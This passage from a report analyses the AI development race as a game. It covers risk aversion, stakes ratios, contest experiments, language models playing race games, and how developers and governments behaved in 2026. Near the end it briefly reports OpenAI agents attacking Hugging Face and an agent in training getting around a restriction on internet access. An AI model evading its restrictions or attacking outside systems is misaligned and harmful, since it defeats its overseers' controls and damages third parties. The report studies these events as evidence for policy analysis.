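The same value of life can be used to calculate how much a society should spend to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers a 1% risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years. Spending can reduce the risk to no less than 0.5%, and spending one full year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. With γ = 2 and no concern for future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

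The curve of utility lowers this number, because once people have given up 15.8% of their consumption, the next dollar is worth 41% more to them than the first was. Halving the risk people face cuts the spending to 8.3%, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises it from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

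A 15.8% share of US output is about $4.4 trillion a year, more than ten times the total cost of the measures Shulman and Thornley propose. Jones assumes that enormous sums can usefully go into safety, but nobody knows whether they can. He adds that the laboratories' actions have huge effects on others, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. Unlike a competing laboratory, the society in his model gets the whole benefit of its spending on safety.

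### The curve inside the race

Give a player in the race γ = 2 and *v* = 6, let a safe win bring unlimited consumption, and count catastrophe as death. The safe win is worth 7, present life 6 and catastrophe 0. If a rival's safe win leaves the player's consumption unchanged, then

$$e=\frac{7-6}{7-0}=0.14.$$

This equals the largest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth, because the player risks the same thing for the same gain. It is below 0.176, so caution is the only equilibrium in the running example. In terms of severity, *W* is 1 and *C* is *v*(γ − 1), or 6.

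If the rival's victory halves the player's consumption, losing is worth 5 and *e* rises to 0.29. Cautious and reckless equilibria then both exist, and the player should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 36% likely to pause. If the rival's victory cuts the player's consumption to a tenth, losing is worth −3, the stakes ratio is 1.43, and both players race. The next table adds other values of γ. For log utility, which has no ceiling, the table uses prizes of 100 and 10,000 times present consumption.

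| Consumption after a rival's win | γ = 1, prize 100 | γ = 1, prize 10,000 | γ = 2, unlimited prize | γ = 3, unlimited prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Halved | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| A tenth | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.43 | 7.7 |

Under log utility, every entry but one is above 0.45, and in those cases racing is the only equilibrium. The exception is 0.43, for a prize of 100 and a rival whose victory does no harm. In that case, a player pauses only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will too.

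A higher γ makes players more cautious in the top row and more reckless in the bottom row. A steeper curve makes gains above present consumption worth less but losses below it hurt more. So for players with a ceiling on their utility, the size of the prize matters much less than what happens to the loser.

The bottom row also shows where these utility functions break down. At γ = 2 and *v* = 6, they imply that life is worse than death below a seventh of present consumption. With Jones's figure of $40,000 for present consumption, that threshold is about $5,700 a year, and many people live on less without wishing to be dead. If a player instead regards the worst defeat as equal to death, *e* is 1, still far too high for a joint pause.

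Some of the remedies in earlier sections require a much smaller sacrifice from the winner when utility has a ceiling. Suppose the winner ends up with 100 times present consumption and gives a tenth of it to a rival of the same size. At γ = 2 the gift barely lowers the winner's utility, and if the rival would otherwise have kept its present consumption, the stakes ratio falls from 0.14 to 0.01. With log utility it falls from 0.43 to 0.20. Guaranteeing that the loser will keep what it already has can lower the ratio even more. For a player that expects to lose three quarters of its consumption if defeated, the guarantee lowers the ratio from 0.57 to 0.14 at γ = 2. As with the windfall clause, a powerful winner might not keep either promise.

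Poorer players are more willing to gamble. Jones makes this point about people in the poorest countries, who have more to gain from growth and less to lose, and it also applies to a race. Suppose that a rival's victory leaves each player no better or worse off, and that both have γ = 2. A player with 30% of the richer player's consumption has a stakes ratio of 0.48 and races even against a careful rival. The richer player has a ratio of 0.14 and pauses whatever its rival does. Only the poorer player races, and the chance of catastrophe is 11%, although both players have the same tastes.

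The ceiling on utility can also make a lasting standstill stable. If nobody builds the technology, a player with γ = 2 keeps a life worth 6 out of a possible 7, so the standstill *N* is worth 0.857 on the scale where a safe win is 1. Racing alone, with a 75% chance of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe, is worth 0.852 if the rival then proceeds carefully and its victory does no harm. The player therefore stays put, by a narrow margin. Under log utility and a prize of 100, the standstill is worth 0.57 and racing alone 0.78, so the player races.

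Longer lives make this standstill much harder to keep. If the winner's AI lengthens life by as much as Jones assumes, the standstill's value falls to 0.64 at γ = 2. The stakes ratio *e*, however, depends on who gets the medicine. If the loser gets it too, every life after the race is worth a third more and *e* stays at 0.14. If only the winner gets it, *e* rises to 0.36 and the reckless equilibrium returns.

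### Risk aversion and effort in contests

In contest theory, risk-averse players often compete less hard, but not always. *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests* (Sahm, 2017) describes two opposing effects. Spending more means giving up safe money for an uncertain prize, which a risk-averse player dislikes (the gambling effect). But it also reduces the chance of losing, which a risk-averse player likes (the self-protection effect). Sahm credits Konrad and Schlesinger (1997) with showing that the net effect on total effort is ambiguous in general.

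In one of Sahm's examples, the two effects cancel exactly. A risk-neutral player competes against a risk-averse one who cares only about the average and the variance of the outcome. When each has an even chance of winning, a little more spending does not change the variance, so both players face the same trade-off. Each spends a quarter of the prize and wins half the time.

Prudence usually breaks the tie. A prudent person would rather face a given gamble when rich than when poor. Since spending makes a player poorer before the result is known, a prudent player spends less. *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* (Treich, 2009) shows that in a contest between identical players, risk aversion lowers effort if the players are also prudent, and that with two players it does so only if they are prudent. All the utility functions used in this section imply prudence. *Risk-Averse Rent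 Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power* (Hillman and Katz, 1984) assumes constant relative risk aversion and many identical contestants, and finds that total spending falls as γ rises.

Suppose two players each have an income of 1 and compete for a prize of 1, with chances of winning proportional to their spending. Risk-neutral players each spend 0.25, while players with γ = 2 each spend 0.19.

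The result depends on who pays for effort. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) studies contests in which only the winner pays, and finds that risk aversion then raises effort instead of lowering it. In the same example, risk-neutral players commit 0.33 each under this rule and players with γ = 2 commit 0.44, because they pay only if they win, when they are richer and the payment reduces their utility less.

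Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, find that the more risk-averse of two players always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, while without it the result varies. Limited liability probably has this effect because a loser that goes bankrupt leaves part of its losses to its creditors. An AI company that builds data centres with borrowed money is closer to the limited-liability case than one that spends its own savings.

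When players spend in one period and learn the result in the next, more risk aversion lowers spending even without prudence, according to Menegatti's *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games* (2020). This timing is a reasonable description of developers' position, since they buy computing power well before anybody knows who will win. People who dislike losses in particular, rather than risk in general, may also hold back. According to *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026), the most effort a contest can draw out falls steadily as loss aversion rises. Sahm reports that most experiments also find lower average effort among risk-averse people, but suggests that prudence may be the real cause, since the two traits tend to go together.

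These results do not carry over directly to precaution. In these contests effort costs a player money, whereas cutting corners raises the chance of catastrophe, and in the running example it does so only if the player wins. Risk aversion then affects the choice only through *e*, and its effect can again go in either direction, as the table of stakes ratios showed. A more risk-averse government might therefore spend less on the race than a less risk-averse one and still take more risks with safety, if it expects defeat to make its people much poorer.

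A company's utility curve may be nearly straight. Its shareholders usually hold many other investments, so they want it to maximise expected profit and leave diversification to them. A prize a hundred times larger is then worth about a hundred times as much to the company, and the ceiling on utility does not limit its incentive to race.

### Power and status

Wealth is a poor explanation for why very rich people would join a dangerous race. At γ = 2, someone who already consumes 100 times the average has a utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7, and should accept no more than about a one-in-700 chance of death for unlimited wealth. A founder that rich who knowingly accepts a 10% risk either has a much less curved utility function or has a reason other than wealth. The founder may hope for a longer life, or believe that a rival would take the same risk with less care.

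The founder may instead want power or status, and the utility of either doesn't have to follow the curve for wealth. Status depends on rank, so one person can rise only if another falls, and a winner can't share first place with the loser. If everyone became ten times richer, nobody's rank would change, so economic growth can satisfy the demand for wealth but not the demand for status.

A small concern for rank can undo the caution that the ceiling produces. Suppose the player with γ = 2, whose consumption would not change if a rival won, also cares about status. Winning adds status worth some fraction of its present life, and losing takes the same amount away. If that fraction is above about 2%, the stakes ratio passes 0.176 and the reckless equilibrium appears. Above about 23%, the ratio passes 0.45 and racing is the only equilibrium left.

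Power is harder to place on a utility curve because people want it for different reasons. A state may want it for protection against the outcomes in the bottom rows of the table of stakes ratios. A credible guarantee of its safety and income would then remove much of its motive to race. A movement that wants to spread its religion or political system may value each additional convert or territory about as much as the last, so its utility is close to linear. If a rival's victory leaves it with a hundredth of what it would have won, and catastrophe has zero utility, its stakes ratio is about 0.99.

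Someone who wants to do as much good as possible with future resources may also have a straight-line utility curve, since helping twice as many people is plausibly twice as good. But they need not care who does the helping. If the rival would use the resources half as well, *e* is 0.5, and if it would use them 90% as well, *e* is 0.1. For such players, the race depends on how much they trust the other side's values, and estimates of γ from people's spending on themselves are irrelevant.

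## Evidence from experiments and from AI developers

The thresholds in earlier sections assume that players weigh a shared loss against a prize and choose the better gamble. Experimenters can test this with small sums of real money, but some of their games include only the shared loss or only the race.

### Groups that must reach a common target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their savings, depending on the group, and they knew this chance from the start. Five of the ten groups playing at 90% reached the target, as did one of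 ten at 50% and none of ten at 10%.

The failures at 10% risk were sensible. Splitting the target equally leaves each group member with €20, while giving nothing leaves each with an average of €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90% (own calculation). Only the 90% game tests whether people can reach a much better equilibrium, and half the groups in it failed. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because nobody can reach the target alone. Suppose each student could only pay €20 or nothing. At 90% risk, paying is worthwhile if there is at least an 11% chance that the other five will all pay. That requires each of the five to be about 64% likely to pay, so moderate doubts about each person are enough to stop the group (own calculation).

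Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, ran a similar game with 286 people over 28 days, reshuffling the groups daily. Each person had 100 points a day, and a group needed 300 to reach its target. The risk of losing the day's points was 60% for half the experiment and 90% for the other half. Groups reached the target 48% of the time at 60% risk and 75% at 90% risk.

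Paying 50 points each is an equilibrium at both risks, but at the higher risk players need less confidence in each other to choose it. For a player who cares about average earnings, paying is worthwhile if the chance that the other five all pay is at least 67% at 60% risk, or 11% at 90% risk (own calculation). For the same player, raising the risk from 60% to 90% has the same effect as making the loss 1.5 times as large, so the comparison is fairly close to a test of severity.

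Szekely and colleagues also asked people how much they would give depending on what they expected from their group. On average, people said they would give 34 points if they expected most of the group to give less than 50 and to think less than 50 was enough, and 52 points if they expected most to give at least 50 and to think everyone should. But 37% would give about the same whatever they expected, and about a quarter would give less if others gave more. People's best replies therefore differed even though they all faced the same loss.

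The order of the risks also mattered. People cooperated more as soon as the risk rose, and kept cooperating for a while after it fell. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, a follow-up that compares behaviour before and after Covid-19 arrived, cautions that people in the first experiment felt the risk only through their earnings.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

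Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that groups that didn't know how large the shared loss would be cooperated almost as well as groups that did, but groups stopped cooperating when they didn't know the threshold for the loss.

Their 2014 follow-up varied how much players knew about the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes its rules. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip that anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought too few, every player lost €15.

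The table shows the results alongside the value of one expensive chip to the player who buys it. The last column gives the loss at which buying the chip would pay for itself. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | €0.95 |
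| 145 to 155 | 40% | €1.55 | €9.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | €0.80 | €19 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | €0.55 | €28.50 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | €0.20 | €95 |

When the threshold is known, a player who stops paying is certain to trigger the loss. An equal share, ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, costs a player €5.25 after the €0.05 that each chip pays back (own calculation). The €15 loss is nearly three times that, so players can be quite wrong about its size without changing their choice. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. As in Tan's model, the severity of the loss is weighted by how much the player's own action changes its probability. A larger loss could make up for the uncertainty if it grew in proportion to the range.

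Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in a repeated game like Milinski's. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. Of the groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% gave at least $120. Other groups started with the same wide range and received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had little effect, with 40% of groups giving at least $120. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the figure to 70%. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although contributions after the narrow warning were clearly higher. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 ($22 per person) that would have guaranteed their safety.

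This result is discouraging for AI. Developers don't know how capable a system has to be before it escapes control, and their estimates are not within 10% of each other. Better measurement of the danger could therefore help a pause more than further argument about how bad the catastrophe would be.

### How far student games speak for states

The average payout in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment was about $20, half of it for turning up. At worst, a participant earned slightly less than the others. No experiment can expose people to a loss as large as the one at risk in the AI race, and behaviour with €40 at stake may not predict behaviour when the risk is extinction.

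The winner's advantage *W* is also close to zero in these games, because a player who gives less than the others ends up richer than they do but doesn't gain power over them. A government deciding whether to slow down has to consider defeat as well, so these success rates are probably too optimistic for a race with a high *W*.

People in the laboratory also give more than self-interest predicts. In the game with the widest range, Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested groups would give about $11 in total, but the real groups gave $101. The players may have wanted to be fair to the five strangers in their group. A government may care less about being fair to a rival state, and its voters may punish it for giving more than its share. However, governments can negotiate for years and inspect each other, which the students could not do.

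The differences between conditions apply best outside the experiments, since the same people, or people like them, played each version. A more probable loss increased cooperation, and an unclear threshold reduced it. The exact percentages are of little use for predicting what Washington and Beijing would do.

### Races in which the loss is private

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put about 340 people in pairs and told them they ran competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and the two companies split it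 if they were level.

Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who never chose Safe. But only a player who won or tied faced that risk, so the loss was private and the experiment doesn't test how the severity of a shared loss affects choices. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the experiment's limitations.

People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. This is surprising, because someone who won by always playing Unsafe would keep the winnings four times in ten at 60% but only once in ten at 90%. Answers to a separate test of attitudes to risk didn't predict behaviour either. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. In level races where the player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (own calculation from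 the study's regression). Players who were behind also took more risks. The findings about the rival's previous move and about being behind come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, and they show associations, not causes. Still, they are what one would expect if players hold back only as long as their rival does.

*Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, compared these people with seven language models playing the same game with the same private loss. Over the first five rounds, the people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

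GPT-5.4-nano resembles people on that measure, but not in its sequences of moves. The researchers compared all the races with eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. The strongest predictor of behavior was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the size of the lead for GPT-5-nano, and the assigned risk for two of the Gemini models.

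It isn't clear that the models understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers retold the same game with a different story and called the moves P and Q, the share of Unsafe moves changed by up to 34 percentage points. The rates above are therefore hard to interpret as strategic choices, let alone as forecasts of what a company or government would do.

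### Language models that face a shared loss

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues did vary the risk of a shared loss, though their players were language models. Five models played Milinski's game at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. For players who care about average earnings, the target is worth reaching only when the risk is above 50%.

Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share of the target at every positive risk. Four also gave money at zero risk, when giving could only make them poorer. The pattern did not change when the instructions no longer said that the group "must" reach the target or hinted at an equal split, wording that may have encouraged giving. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered cut most of the giving at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

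Several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but still contributed the same amount. When five scripted partners never contributed, the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently.

People in the same kind of game respond strongly to risk, so these models are poor substitutes for people in studying how risk affects behavior. If a researcher simulated an AI race with such agents and found that the severity of the catastrophe made no difference, that result might be true only of the agents.

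Huynh and colleagues also worked out which models would spread if players copied whoever earned more. Within a group, the player who gives least expects to earn more than the others, whether or not the group reaches its target, unless failure is certain to cost everyone everything. If the whole population is a single group of six, copying therefore favours the model that gives least, and groups fail more often. In a randomly mixing population of 30, copying favours the model that gives exactly its share when the risk is moderate or high. The race to advanced AI is closer to the first case, because it has few leading competitors and they compare themselves mainly with each other.

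### What experts and the public believe

Players in the experiments are told the odds, but players in the real race have to form their own beliefs. Roussel and colleagues argue that those beliefs are moving in a helpful direction. As more people take loss of control seriously, the perceived severity *C* rises, and a moratorium may be closer than most people assume.

Their expert evidence doesn't show a rise. The more recent survey behind their 15% risk figure, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, appeared in a journal in 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023. That survey and two earlier ones in the same series, from 2016 and 2022, asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in all three.

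The polls of the public that Roussel and colleagues cite ask different questions at different times:

- In a YouGov poll of April 2023, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a month later, 61% thought that AI threatened humanity's future.
- In a poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

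These can't show a trend. The institute also campaigns for a ban, and two of Roussel's co-authors work there. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share of Americans who said they were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Most of the increase came at once, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and the question isn't about catastrophe.

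Roussel and colleagues also cite government action in 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so that example now counts against their argument. Founding an institute is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

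Even a real rise in concern might not have the effect they expect. None of these surveys measures how bad people think a catastrophe would be compared with a rival's victory, which is what the stakes ratio *e* captures. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may still think defeat would be nearly as bad. People concerned about AI can also believe that it will determine who runs the world, in which case *W* rises along with *C* and *e* may not fall.

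Greater concern may also mean a higher estimate of the risk *q*, with no change in *C*. In Roussel and colleagues' contest, a riskier race is also a faster one, so more worried states would find a joint pause easier to keep but would be even less willing to pause first. The argument is right that concern can make a joint pause possible, but it gives little evidence that the governments that would have to agree to one have become more concerned.

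### What developers and governments did in 2026

Behaviour is better evidence of preferences than polls are. A player that pauses whatever its rivals do is above the unilateral threshold, one that pauses only if its rivals do is between the cooperation and unilateral thresholds, and one that races regardless is below the cooperation threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On paper, Anthropic went from pausing whatever rivals did to pausing only when it has a significant lead. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues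 predict the second policy over a wide range of severities, because a clear leader pauses against a racing rival at a much lower severity than a player with no lead.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows a company least. The other two depend on rivals. The news agency ANI reported the replies in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not agree. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need to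 slow down together and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen on its own.

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped a release planned for October.

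OpenAI did not make any of this depend on its rivals' actions, so it looks like pausing regardless. But an agent that breaks into other companies' computers harms OpenAI directly, through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A selfish company with no fear of extinction would also stop to fix such a fault. Such private costs, like the liability in Tan's model, can make a company careful without any shared loss.

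The American president, Donald Trump, took the opposite position. In late September, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Taken literally, this means the United States would race regardless of what others do. But a few days earlier, his government had agreed with China to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. If Trump expects to bargain, he has a reason to sound unwilling to stop.

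| Conduct in 2026 | Closest category | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February | Pauses only with a clear lead | Commercial pressure; a pledge that had become costly |
| Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, September | Pauses if rivals do | Publicity; a wish for rules that also bind competitors |
| Zuckerberg's reply, September | Own delays, no joint pause | An unfinished product; a wish to catch up |
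| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Pauses whatever rivals do, briefly | Security failures; investigations |
| Trump's statements, September | Races regardless | Bargaining with China; domestic politics |

The essay and the replies to it are the hardest to classify, because even a player that would cheat on any pause has reason to call for one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player sincerely prefers an agreement to a race but would break the agreement if it could.

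In lab experiments, promises like these help most when the danger is well defined. In the studies that Hurlstone and colleagues review, groups that knew the threshold proposed, pledged and gave similar amounts, while groups that didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed and gave even less. The executives' promises resemble those of the groups that didn't know the threshold, since nobody has agreed on the level of capability at which a company should slow down.

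A better test is what a company does once a rival has visibly stopped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted initial access, within a week of OpenAI's September pause. Neither is strong evidence, because both companies must have built these models earlier, and a rival that pauses to fix a security fault isn't offering a joint pause. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, and OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Rivals can't infer from either event whether OpenAI or the United States would hold back if they did.
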